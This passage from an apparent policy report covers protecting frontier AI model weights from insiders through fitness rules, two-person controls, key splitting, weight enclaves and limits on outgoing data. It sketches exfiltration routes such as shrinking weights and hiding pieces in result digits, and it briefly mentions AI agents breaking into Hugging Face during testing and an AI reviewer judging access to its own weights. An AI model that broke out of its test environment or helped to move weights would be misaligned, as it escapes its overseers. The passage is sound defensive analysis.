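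The NRC also treats avoiding substance abuse as evidence that a person is trustworthy and reliable. Serious addiction is a reason for concern, since people with one may neglect their duties or need money. But avoiding drugs is only weak evidence of trustworthiness, because a disciplined spy can avoid them too.

### What the law allows

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, not by private employers, but it would apply to testing if a federal rule made AI companies test their staff. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that tests by private railroads under federal regulations were searches. It upheld the tests even though they required neither a warrant nor suspicion of a particular worker. The regulations covered testing after serious accidents and certain safety violations, and the Court reasoned that an impaired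 train crew could cause great loss of life before a supervisor noticed anything wrong.

*National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab*, decided the same day, is more useful for rules on weights because part of it concerned secrets. The Customs Service required drug tests for employees seeking certain jobs. The Court upheld the tests for jobs that involved intercepting drugs or carrying guns, partly because of the danger of bribery. It also accepted that the government could test people who would handle truly sensitive information. But the Service's list for that category included messengers and accountants, so the Court sent the case back to determine whether they would actually see such information.

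Later that year, in *Harmon v. Thornburgh*, a federal appeals court allowed random tests of Justice Department staff with top secret clearances but not of the department's criminal prosecutors as a group. A rule limited to people who can copy frontier weights would fit these two cases fairly well, but one covering all 3,000 employees of the hypothetical developer would be open to the objection in *Von Raab*.

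The nuclear precedent is broader, because in *IBEW Local 1245 v. NRC* (1992) the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld random tests of clerical workers who had unescorted access to a plant's protected area. The case would give a government lawyer only weak support for testing an AI company's office staff, because the court was weighing the workers' privacy against the danger of a nuclear accident, and a clerk at an AI company usually has no access to the weights. The Supreme Court also became less tolerant of symbolic testing. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), it struck down Georgia's drug tests for political candidates, partly because the state had shown no real drug problem among them.

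Disability law applies to private employers whether or not the government requires the tests. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can't ask about disabilities or require a medical examination before making a job offer. After the offer, it can require an examination if it examines everyone entering the same kind of job. For current employees, medical questions and examinations must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. An alcohol test generally counts as a medical examination, though a test for illegal drugs doesn't, so a company that gave everyone random breath tests would have to meet that standard. A supervisor could ask an administrator how long they had slept, but would have to be more careful about asking whether they had a sleep disorder.

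The act names the NRC, the Defense Department and the Department of Transportation, and lets employers hold staff to those agencies' drug and alcohol standards. A statute on access to model weights should likewise let employers hold staff to its own drug and alcohol rules.

California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, is stricter. Its constitution protects privacy against private companies as well as the government. A railroad there fired a computer programmer for refusing an unannounced urine test, and in *Luck v. Southern Pacific Transportation Co.* (1990) a state appeals court upheld an award to her because her job had no direct part in safety. California's Supreme Court has since made such privacy claims harder to win, so the case is less of an obstacle than it was. But an AI developer that started randomly testing its programmers on its own initiative would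 still take a legal risk.

Since January 2024, most California employers can't punish people for using cannabis off duty and away from work, or for a test that finds only nonpsychoactive cannabis metabolites. Part 26 requires a test for a marijuana metabolite, so a San Francisco developer that voluntarily copied the nuclear panel couldn't act on that result for most of its staff. The California law doesn't override federal testing requirements, including those that come with federal funding or contracts, and it doesn't protect people in jobs that need a federal background investigation or clearance. A binding federal rule could therefore require the full panel, but a voluntary industry standard couldn't override state law.

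### How much to carry over

There is a reasonable case for adopting the whole program. Random tests treat everyone alike, whereas tests for cause depend on a manager's suspicion, which may be mistaken or malicious. A rule for the whole industry would also stop developers from recruiting one another's staff by promising no drug tests. A single theft of weights could do so much damage that even a small reduction in risk might justify some unpleasantness for staff.

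The drug tests don't clearly reduce risk even slightly. They would put medical information about valuable targets into another company's files and drive away some honest researchers, while producing perhaps one positive result a year. The evidence that they catch impaired workers does very little to show whether they catch people who steal.

The opposite view is that a developer should fix its systems instead of testing its staff, because an administrator's fatigue matters less if no single mistake can release the weights. The NRC accepts a version of this argument for very small reactors. Under a rule it proposed in May 2026, an operator could design its own fitness program if it showed that a credible operator or maintenance error couldn't expose anyone to more than 1 rem of radiation, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The operator would still need some fitness program, and it would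 have to prove its claim about errors first. An AI regulator could offer developers a similar option, but a developer whose administrators can change the controls themselves would find it hard to prove that no single mistake could release the weights.

Limiting hours and evaluating people for cause seems the best starting point for the 40 administrators. Leaving out the random tests has a nuclear precedent. A section of Part 26, reproduced by FindLaw, lets companies building a reactor choose a fitness monitoring program for construction workers instead. If someone reported that an administrator seemed drunk or dangerously tired, the AI company would immediately pause that person's access and have an independent clinician evaluate them. The clinician would tell the company whether the person was fit to approve requests, without giving a diagnosis.

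The 300 researchers don't need the same limits on their whole working day. After 17 hours at work, a researcher could keep analyzing results while the system blocked them from moving weights or changing permissions until they had rested. This would be easy to enforce because the system already identifies who is making the request, though it would need an honest record of hours worked elsewhere.

Emergencies are harder because an attack may begin at night and administrators may have to work through it. The developer can avoid relying on waivers by having enough people to relieve them. Keeping two administrators on duty at all times takes 336 hours of work a week, which requires at least seven people at the nuclear average of 54 hours each, or nine at 40 hours, before allowing for holidays and illness. A developer could therefore cut its custodians to the low tens, as some of the experts RAND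 interviewed wanted, and still have enough to relieve those on duty.

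## Requiring two people for critical actions

Keeping two administrators on duty protects a model's weights only if neither can copy them alone. Nuclear organizations have rules for this, called two-person integrity, two-person control or the two-person concept, depending on the agency. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines the concept as a way of operating in which no lone person has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or another crucial asset.

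Companies often use similar terms for weaker arrangements. Suppose a drive fails in the storage system that holds a model's weights and a technician has to replace it.

| Arrangement | How the job works | What a dishonest technician could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Escort | An employee who may know nothing about storage stays with the technician | Copy a drive in front of someone who doesn't realize what is happening |
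| Separation of duties | One person orders the replacement and another installs it | Take data while alone with the open rack |
| Second signature | A manager signs the work order | Almost anything, if the paperwork looks normal |
| Dual authorization | The rack unlocks only after two people approve | Misuse the rack once it is open |
| Two-person integrity | Two qualified people stay with the open rack until they lock it | Very little, unless the other person is careless or an accomplice |

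Two-person integrity requires two people to watch each other, whereas an escort watches a visitor without being watched. Dual authorization requires two people to approve a computer command, but it doesn't cover what someone does after the approval. A rule for weights needs both, because a thief could copy the file by typing a command or by gaining physical access to the machine.

### What nuclear rules require of the pair

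The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) required both members of a two-person team to be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, trained, and assigned to the specific task. They also had to know the task's safety and security requirements and be able to promptly detect an incorrect or unauthorized act, so a cleared officer who didn't understand the work could not serve as the second person.

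The Air Force marked out no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people had to be present during any task. A violation occurred whenever someone alone in the zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or critical component, even if they did nothing. A team member could briefly go out of sight, for example into a lavatory inside the zone, if nothing there gave access to the weapon and the others knew where the person was and why. This is a good model for a rule on weights because an inspector can check whether someone had an opportunity, even if the developer never finds out whether they used it.

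Several smaller provisions dealt with ways around the rule:

- Two people with only interim certification could not form a team.
- The guard who controlled entry to a zone could not team up with someone inside it.
- A visitor who didn't qualify for a team needed an escort of two qualified people.
- The people who stored tamper seals could not be the ones who installed them.

Older texts contain the same main requirements. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* required both people to have technical knowledge and to be "in a position to detect" unauthorized operations, so an expert in the next room would not have qualified. A 1996 Department of Defense manual required two authorized people during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allowed otherwise.

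Neither person should be able to defeat the control alone. In US missile silos, the crew must turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in time, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. A Department of Defense directive bars people with "Sigma 14" access from any two-person team that could gain access to a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 data includes ways of defeating the safeguards against unauthorized use, and people who know them are a poor choice to guard a weapon, however trustworthy they are.

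The NRC requires two people at particular steps in handling weapons-usable material. Under section 73.46 of its regulations, a team of at least two people must be present when a company packs the material for shipment, to witness the weighing and a measurement of the contents and to inspect the seals. Two people must also scan and seal drums of contaminated waste, and neither may have access to the areas where the company processes and stores the material. A thief who hid plutonium in the waste would therefore need help from someone who works elsewhere.

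Cryptographic keys are the closest precedent for weights, since a key is also information that someone can copy while leaving the original in place. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for classified US government systems, defines two-person integrity as a way of storing and handling certain keys that prevents anyone from accessing them alone. Both people must be able to detect incorrect procedures. A safe can have two combination locks, for example, with nobody knowing both combinations. This works as long as the key stays in the safe or in the equipment that uses it. Once two people have opened the safe, the locks can't prevent one of them from photographing the key, so the other has to watch.

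### The same conditions in software

A computer can enforce some of these conditions better than a safety officer. Before running a command, it can check that both approvers are on the current list, have finished vetting and have had enough rest. It can also reject a pair of new employees who both have provisional access, as the Air Force rejected pairs in which both people had interim certification.

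Making sure that the second person can recognize a wrong act is harder. An approver who sees only "sync checkpoint for evaluation" is relying on the requester's description. The system should work out from the command itself, and display, which model it reads, how much data it moves, where the data goes, and whether anyone has sent weights there before. It should then run exactly the version the approver saw, so that a requester can't get approval for a harmless script and then change it.

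Even a clear description may not be enough, because several harmless-looking commands can add up to a theft. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current AI chips lack ways to prevent attacks that combine individually authorized operations to extract data. An approver who handles requests one at a time is unlikely to notice such an attack. The approval screen should therefore show the requester's recent activity and the total amount of data that has left the system.

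The requirement that both people be present throughout has no exact equivalent in software. If a second person approves a single command, and the system runs only that command, nobody needs to watch. But if the second person approves two hours of open access, the requester could do many things the approver never considered, so the approver would have to follow the session live and be able to end it. A recording would only help an investigator afterward.

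The system must also count people rather than accounts. An administrator who can create accounts might approve their own request under another name, and an intruder might take over two employees' accounts. Requiring each approver to touch a physical security key makes both harder. Similarly, if an employee's AI agent asks for access and the same employee approves it, only one person has taken part.

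#### Splitting a key among several people

A developer can encrypt the stored weights and divide the decryption key so that recovering it requires any *m* of its *n* holders to act together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979. For *m* = 2, the developer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and gives each holder one point on the line.

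Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Three holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the *y*-axis at 7. One holder alone has a single point, and a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the secret. To require three holders (*m* = 3), they use a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

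The number of people who hold shares, *n*, can be larger than the number needed, *m*, so the developer doesn't lose access to the model if someone is ill or loses a share. With five holders and *m* = 2, three can be absent. But any of ten pairs of holders could then steal the model together, compared with one pair if there are only two holders.

Splitting the key protects the weights only while the file stays encrypted. If the holders combine their shares on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the complete key and use it alone from then on. The developer should instead combine the shares inside a tamper-resistant device that never releases the key. The weights also have to be decrypted whenever the model runs, which for a deployed model is all day. The draft SL5 Standard therefore calls for chips that decrypt data only inside themselves and encrypt it again before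 the host computer can read it. Commercial chips don't yet fully meet the standard's requirements.

#### Where the system checks for two approvals

Dual authorization is safest when the device that holds the key or file enforces it. Many companies instead use an approval tool that gives the requester an ordinary login after a colleague agrees. Anyone who can get such a login another way, including the people who maintain the tool, can bypass it. A rule should therefore require two people for any change to the approval system, such as adding an approver, switching off a log or raising the limit on outgoing data. The people who can make such changes shouldn't also serve as approvers, for the same reason the Pentagon excludes people with Sigma 14 access.

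Machine rooms need a physical version of the two-person rule. The SL5 draft requires interlocking doors with sensors that stop one person from following another in. Because these doors admit people one at a time, the first person in and the last person out are briefly alone. Locking each rack separately, with a lock that needs both people to open, would prevent either from opening a rack during that time.

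Under the SL5 draft, a developer moving more data out of a weight enclave than the bandwidth limit allows must use encrypted physical media. This closely resembles packing plutonium for shipment. Two people could together confirm which files are on the drive, seal it and record the seal number. A different pair could check the seal on arrival.

### What AI companies say they do

By 2023, people were proposing that AI companies borrow this practice from nuclear security. That year, Costafreda-Fu, Peterson and Illies called two-party control "a first step" in *Setting a High Standard for Frontier Model Security*, and wanted companies to adopt such practices voluntarily before governments enforced them. In July, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended a design in which nobody has persistent access to critical systems. Employees who need access ask a coworker for it, give a business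 reason and receive access for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, and argued that even small AI companies could manage it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's system for controlling access to model weights. Any employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, provide a justification and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the environments where weights are kept, aiming eventually to make it very hard to extract a whole model before someone notices.

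By the definitions above, this is dual authorization. Anthropic doesn't say that the second party watches what the requester does with the access. Requiring a second person's approval still makes theft harder, particularly for an outsider who has taken over one account, which is the benefit the company emphasizes. An employee with a plausible reason to use the weights gets less scrutiny, and after approval the main protection against theft is the limit on outgoing data.

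The AI Safety Level 3 standard in the 2025 document is meant to stop "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process weights. "Sophisticated" insiders, including anyone who can request time-limited access to such systems, are out of scope. Anthropic therefore doesn't promise that the standard will withstand dishonesty by the employees who use the two-party control every day. It said it was committed to improving this for higher security levels and was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

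*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the industry, places frontier developers at roughly RAND's SL3, which is supposed to withstand insiders. That rating seems too high for Anthropic's protection against insiders in 2025, given what the company excluded.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of October 19, 2026, stated that protections for the relevant models would stay at least as rigorous as they were in February. The roadmap doesn't mention two-party control by name. It sets a target of January 1, 2027 for keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behavior by people and AI systems. The company has also built prototype environments cut off from outside networks and plans to run some models in such environments soon. It gave less attention to equivalent physical security in those prototypes, but has added data center security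 to its goals.

OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to the storage holding its research models' weights needed approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, described a security level at which the company's tools would prevent people outside the core research team from accessing raw weights unilaterally, with exceptions for business need. Exempting the core team would have mattered a good deal, since those researchers routinely have the most contact with the weights. The framework's 2025 versions refer mainly to RAND's security levels.

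A description of an approval system can't show how carefully people use it. A regulator would need to know how many requests approvers receive, how many they refuse, how long they spend on each, and how often someone uses an exception. Developers could report these figures without revealing anything that would help a thief.

A second approver inside the company also has no control over outsiders who run the hardware. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the company that provides the computing power. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework.) If a cloud provider's technicians can read a server's memory, they can get the weights without approval from anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic does require its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and approval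 for access to deployed models.

#### The SL5 draft

The draft SL5 Standard is the only one of these texts that requires both dual authorization and two-person integrity. Two people must approve critical operations on protected models or on the keys that protect them, and a technical system must enforce this by splitting keys or requiring several approvals. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in a Red Zone, the area that contains the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues justify the approvals partly on the grounds that private vetting is weak. That is sensible, because a company that can't be sure about an employee can at least avoid relying on that employee alone.

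The draft leaves each company to decide which commands count as critical. A binding rule should set a minimum list that includes copying weights out of an enclave, releasing a decryption key, deleting the last backup, and changing who can approve requests. Otherwise, a company could require two people for one rarely used command and claim to comply.

The draft should also be clearer about visitors. It requires one person from the highest staff level to escort a visitor continuously, but two "authorized individuals" to be in the room. If a company counted the visitor as one of the two, a repair technician and a single custodian could be alone with the machines. The Air Force avoided this by requiring a full team to escort visitors.

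### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator privileges at the National Security Agency, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. The NSA announced a two-person rule soon after he made some of them public. The rule was one of 40 measures, together called Secure-the-Net, that the agency began in June 2013 to tighten its controls on insiders.

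The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined a measure requiring two-person access controls for data centers and machine rooms. Accounts of the episode often describe a broader rule, that no system administrator may work alone. The NSA had a separate measure for administrators, two-stage authentication, but didn't extend it to all its high-risk users.

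The auditors visited four sites between January and July 2016 and looked at seven of the 40 measures. They found that the NSA had carried out two effectively, two partly and three ineffectively. The two-person rule was one of the two carried out partly. Staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing access to the rooms, but at three of the four sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside. The NSA also lacked guidance on managing keys and didn't sufficiently oversee people inside the rooms.

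Two people could enter correctly, and one could then open a rack while the other wasn't watching. The Air Force would have asked whether a lone person had an opportunity to tamper, which can't be determined from a check on entry.

The NSA also didn't know how many users had privileged access before its reforms, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, because it had relied on a manually kept spreadsheet that it no longer had. It removed privileges from some people and made them reapply by email, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had culled its system administrators. The Inspector General's auditors found that the NSA had removed privileges from people who didn't need them, but the agency couldn't document an overall reduction. It had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 measures were complete.

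Agency officials replied that they had acted urgently after a serious breach and that no single measure can remove every risk. Both points are fair. The audit covers only four sites, which the auditors didn't choose at random, and its public version omits many details. It provides no evidence on whether two-person entry prevented any thefts.

The NSA's experience gives some idea of how long a two-person rule takes to put in place. The agency had experience with classified material, government investigators to vet its staff and an embarrassing theft to motivate it, but it still hadn't finished after three years. An AI regulator should probably expect early reports of full compliance to be too optimistic, and send someone to check that the server racks are locked.

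### Collusion and careless approval in numbers

The hypothetical developer has 40 administrators. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are honest is 0.99^40, or about 67 percent. The chance of exactly one corrupt administrator is 40 × 0.01 × 0.99^39, or about 27 percent. That leaves:

- a 33 percent chance of at least one corrupt administrator
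- a 6 percent chance of at least two

If one person can copy the weights, the developer is exposed in the 33 percent of cases with at least one corrupt administrator. If copying takes two people, and honest approvers always spot a bad request, the exposure falls to 6 percent. The developer doesn't need to know who is corrupt to get this reduction.

But approvers make mistakes. Suppose they wave through 30 percent of bad requests, and that a refusal has no consequences because the requester can say it was a misunderstanding. A lone insider fails three times in a row with probability 0.7^3, or 34 percent, and so succeeds within three attempts 66 percent of the time. The overall chance of a theft is then about:

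0.27 × 0.66 + 0.06 ≈ 0.24, or 24 percent.

This assumes that a lone insider makes the three attempts and that two corrupt administrators find each other. Perfect approvers would have cut the risk by 27 percentage points, while these cut it by only 9. The developer could improve on that by having approvers look more carefully or by treating refusals more seriously:

| Bad requests approved | Lone insider's success within three attempts | Success if the first refusal ends access |
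|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 30% |
| 10% | 27% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 5% |

Investigating every refusal would more than halve the insider's chances, even if approvers were no more attentive. Honest people would be investigated too, because colleagues sometimes refuse their requests. A developer could pause the requester's access to the weights for a day while someone from another team looked into the request. That response is mild enough that approvers wouldn't hesitate to refuse.

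A second approver helps less than one might expect. If two approvers each independently approve 30 percent of bad requests, a lone insider who tries three times still has about a 25 percent chance of succeeding. In practice, their decisions wouldn't be independent, since each may assume that the other has checked.

The 6 percent figure for collusion is also uncertain. Corruption may spread, because an administrator recruited by a foreign government can suggest a friend who needs money. But two corrupt administrators might work for different governments and never learn of each other. The calculation is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting thefts.

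### Making collusion harder

An insider who can choose the approver needs one accomplice among 39 colleagues. If the system picks the approver at random, an insider with one accomplice has a 1 in 39 chance (about 2.6 percent) of getting that person on any given request. A developer with only two administrators on duty can't randomize approvals this way, because each knows who will approve the other's requests. It could send requests to rested administrators at another site, or at least change the pairs unpredictably from shift to shift. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose security controls the SL5 draft builds on, also suggests rotating these duties to reduce collusion.

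Having fewer administrators also reduces the risk. If each has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, cutting their number from 40 to ten lowers the chance that at least two are corrupt from 6 percent to about 0.4 percent. Keeping all 40 but requiring three people for an action would lower the chance that enough of them are corrupt to about 0.7 percent. The smaller group seems preferable where the workload allows it, since the people who vet and observe staff can also give each administrator more attention.

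Pairing can also partly compensate for limited vetting. The Air Force allowed foreign nationals on two-person teams at allied bases, where the host country ran an equivalent reliability program. An AI developer might let a researcher whose records abroad are hard to check work with weights as long as the approver has passed the most thorough background investigation. This would limit the harm to the company if it has misjudged the researcher, though the company would still know no more about them.

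### Rank, habit and emergencies

An approver may find it hard to refuse a senior person. If the head of research asks for a copy of a model the night before a launch, a junior administrator could see that the destination is wrong and still approve. Members of an Air Force team had a duty to take "immediate, positive steps" to stop an unauthorized act, and military personnel who ignored the main requirements could face discipline under military law. A company can't impose that kind of obligation, but it can choose approvers from outside the requester's chain of command and forbid managers from punishing a refusal. It should also prevent executives from granting themselves exceptions. If an executive wants to overrule an approver, a second qualified person should have to review the request from the start.

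Most careless approvals will probably come from habit. Someone who sees 50 legitimate requests a day soon stops expecting a bad one. The best remedy is to have software handle routine requests that can't release weights, so that people review fewer. The developer can also plant occasional bad requests and count how many are approved, which would replace the invented 30 percent with a measured rate. Approvers should know about these tests, and a failed test should lead to training or a lighter workload. If approvers were fired for failing, they would start refusing anything unfamiliar.

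An AI check on every request would be a useful addition, but it shouldn't replace the human approver. Some companies may want to use an AI model as the second person because it doesn't get tired, and Anthropic already uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. However, an employee with access to the same model could privately try different justifications until one worked, which is much riskier to attempt with a colleague. The model might also be reviewing requests for access to its own weights.

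Emergencies create pressure to let one person act alone. The Air Force let teams depart from its two-person rule if an emergency immediately threatened people's safety or a weapon's security, but required them to report the departure at once. Exercises didn't count as emergencies. A similar exception for AI that was too general could be dangerous, because an attacker could cause an outage and then use the confusion to request an override.

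Most emergencies involving weights call for stopping something, such as a suspicious transfer, a compromised account or a whole server. One person should be able to do this alone, since the harm from a mistaken shutdown is usually temporary. Emergencies rarely require one person to send the weights somewhere new. A rule could therefore let anyone on duty disconnect a system but require two people to reconnect it, release a key or move a copy. Deleting weights should also require two people, unless a protected backup exists.

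Restoring service might still be urgent, for example if a hospital depended on the model. If the second administrator on duty can't be reached, the system could call others until one responds. If a developer insists on letting one person restore service alone, it should keep that person from taking the model by limiting their access to restarting an approved copy inside the enclave, alerting people outside the team as soon as the access is used, and making it expire within an hour.

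## Fitting the rules to research that needs broad access

A second approver is easy to find for something that happens twice a week, such as moving a copy of a model's weights to another data center. But researchers run programs on those weights all day, and having a colleague check every program would slow research badly. Nuclear plants have less of this problem because operators know most tasks in advance and write procedures for them, whereas a researcher often can't plan the next experiment until the last one finishes. However, very few of these experiments require anyone to have a copy of the weights.

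### What each kind of work needs from the weights

Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights so far, so that a crash loses hours of work instead of the whole run. The people operating the run monitor its progress, replace failed machines and restart from the last checkpoint. They don't need to open the checkpoints themselves, since the software can read and write them with its own permissions. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. A long run can leave hundreds of these copies. One operator should be able to start, stop and restart the run alone, but copying a checkpoint anywhere else should require two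 people.

Debugging a failed checkpoint comes closest to needing direct access to the weights file. If a model suddenly gets worse after a restart, an engineer may want to know whether one machine saved an outdated piece or whether some numbers have become invalid. A report on the file is usually enough. Without showing the engineer the weights, a program can list how many numbers each part contains, how many are invalid and how large the largest is. If the report doesn't explain the fault, the engineer may have to explore the file interactively, and a second engineer who understands checkpoints should watch.

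A researcher who fine-tunes a model needs to use the new version but doesn't need to take it out of protected storage. It should stay there with the original, since it is just as valuable to a thief. A second person should check the training examples before the new version goes to customers, because training on them could give the model a hidden behavior.

Interpretability researchers record a model's activations, change some of them and see how its answers change. They need to run computations on the weights that no existing program performs, often with new code several times a day. They can do this inside a weight enclave with a limit on outgoing data, though both controls hinder them more than anyone else.

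Safety evaluators give a model tasks and study what it does, for example to see whether it can plan a cyberattack. Most only need to query the model, though often a version without its usual refusals. A few also need to fine-tune it, to learn how dangerous a thief could make it. Much of the danger in this work comes from the model's own actions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and protecting the weights file wouldn't have stopped them. A sandbox (an isolated test environment) and limits on each account therefore suit evaluations better than approval of each query. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also relies on sandboxes to contain models during research.

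### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators such as METR do similar work and also don't need a copy of the weights. They can query the model remotely, or send code to the enclave and receive the results. If a developer sent them a copy, they would have to protect it as well as the developer does, which few nonprofits could afford.

This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the developer's staff would approve the code that tests their own company's model. They could delay an unwelcome test until after the launch. A rule should let them refuse an evaluator's code only if it might release weights or damage the system, and should set a deadline for the decision. The regulator should receive a copy of every refusal, and the reviewer shouldn't belong to the team that built the model.

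Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that can read them could train the model to answer them. Evaluators could encrypt the questions until they reach the enclave, but the developer runs the enclave's machines, so evaluators would still have to trust the developer to some extent.

Evaluators who only query a model need no stricter vetting than employees who do the same, but those who run their own code on the weights should pass the same checks as the developer's researchers. A handful of organizations test models for several developers, so letting one developer rely on another's investigation, as nuclear operators do, would avoid much repeated vetting. But someone with access at three developers is a better target for an intelligence service than an employee of one.

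Some kinds of access also reveal technical secrets. Anthropic withholds its model architectures from METR, but it could hardly withhold them from outside interpretability researchers, because a full set of activations shows how many layers a model has and how large each one is.

### Bringing the code to the weights

Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers and model weights, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. With a weight enclave, researchers instead send their programs to the machines that hold the weights. The draft SL5 Standard puts all direct use of protected models, including training, fine-tuning and interpretability, inside enclaves. An enclave runs only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature, and the signature lets the machine confirm that nobody has changed the code since.

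A researcher would write an experiment outside the enclave, try it on a less capable model, and submit it for testing and signing. The enclave would then run it and return the result. Thiergart and colleagues would keep early prototypes outside the enclave, on the wider protected network, where code can run without a full human review. Experiments that AI models write and carry out would also stay there, on confined machines with few privileges.

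The draft bans interactive coding inside enclaves, which could be expensive when something breaks. Suppose an engineer needs five attempts to find out why a checkpoint failed, and each new diagnostic program takes a day to test and sign. The same five attempts might take an hour in an interactive session. Leaving 10,000 chips idle for those five days would cost $2.4 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. The ban therefore seems too strict for a broken training run. The developer could instead allow a session that a second engineer watches, with the limit on outgoing data still in force.

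Each enclave must also be in a single facility, which may make it infeasible to spread one training run across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest carrying updates between sites on physical drives once a day. They also leave open whether their proposed checks on sequences of operations are feasible for training, interpretability and other expected uses.

### Limiting what comes out

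An insider's malicious code may pass review. The limit on outgoing data is meant for this case, and the SL5 draft calls for hardware to enforce it so that it works even if nobody notices the theft.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or 2 terabytes, and the enclave can send out 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 200 days to copy the model. But the thief could first round each weight to half a byte, which often makes a model only slightly worse. The file would then be 500 gigabytes and take 50 days. A developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing. It should also track how much each person takes out over several months, since a patient thief could stay well below the daily limit.

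The same allowance restricts researchers who record activations much more than people who work with text. Ten gigabytes holds about 2 billion tokens of text, far more than 300 people could read in a day. But if a model has 100 layers and each passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers, it produces 2 megabytes of activations for every token. A 1,000-token prompt would then produce 2 gigabytes, and five such prompts would use up the whole company's allowance for the day.

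Researchers can avoid most of this by analyzing activations before anything leaves the enclave. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. Inside the enclave, she can train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in the activations. A simple probe for one layer consists of about 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes. Thiergart and colleagues suggest similar ways to send out less data, such as combining results inside the enclave or removing a model's written reasoning from its answers. Removing the reasoning would be a poor default for safety researchers, who often need to read it.

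The data that gets out under the limit can still be valuable. A thief could collect answers to train an imitation of the model, or hide pieces of the weights in the last digits of experimental results. The limit slows both, but it does nothing to protect a discovery. Thiergart noted in her talk that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code, which would pass through any limit researchers could work with.

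The method also depends on the model being much larger than the output people need from it, as the SL5 draft acknowledges. If a deployed model sends customers a trillion tokens a day, it outputs about 4 terabytes of text, twice its own size. A daily limit therefore protects weights much better in a research enclave than on public-facing servers.

### How much review the work would need

The hypothetical developer has 300 researchers who need to work on the weights. If each runs five jobs a day, they run 1,500 jobs a day. Reviewing each job for ten minutes would take 250 hours a day, or the full working day of about 31 people who understand research code. Many of these reviewers would soon be approving jobs out of habit.

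The developer can pre-approve standard jobs instead of reviewing each one. Two people review a program once, and researchers then run it as often as they like, choosing settings from a fixed range. An evaluation program might let a researcher pick the questions and the model version, but it would return only answers and scores. If such programs cover 98 percent of jobs, 30 jobs a day still need individual review, which takes five hours.

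| What people review | Reviews per day | Hours per day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every job | 1,500 | 250 | 31 |
| Exceptions, at 10% of jobs | 150 | 25 | 3 |
| Exceptions, at 2% of jobs | 30 | 5 | Less than 1 |
| Exceptions, at 2%, if AI agents run ten times as many jobs | 300 | 50 | 6 |

The five-hour figure is probably too low. Exceptions are the unusual jobs, so they may take 30 minutes each to review, or 15 hours a day. Changes to the approved programs also need review. If the developer has 50 programs and changes each one once a week, and two people spend an hour each on every change, that adds 100 hours a week, or 20 hours per working day. The total of 35 hours a day is still only a seventh of the time needed to review every job.

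Pre-approval fails if a program is too flexible. A setting that accepts new code, or lets the researcher choose where the results go, would allow almost anything to pass as a standard job. The reviewers should look for such settings first.

Exploratory work is hard to divide into separate jobs, so a second person can instead approve a whole session, specifying the model, purpose, time limit and data allowance, and then watch it live. Watching a two-hour session takes as long as twelve ten-minute reviews, so it saves the reviewer time only if the researcher would otherwise submit more than twelve requests. Debugging can easily require that many, but a routine evaluation won't.

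#### Smaller models and emergency access

Much open-ended research doesn't need the newest model. Someone developing an interpretability method can begin with an open-weight model, which needs no guarding because anyone can download it, and use the frontier model only to check whether the result holds. It won't always hold, because some behaviors may appear only in more capable models. An older model from the same company is a useful compromise, but it can still be dangerous if stolen, so the company should assess what a thief could do with it today before relaxing the access rules.

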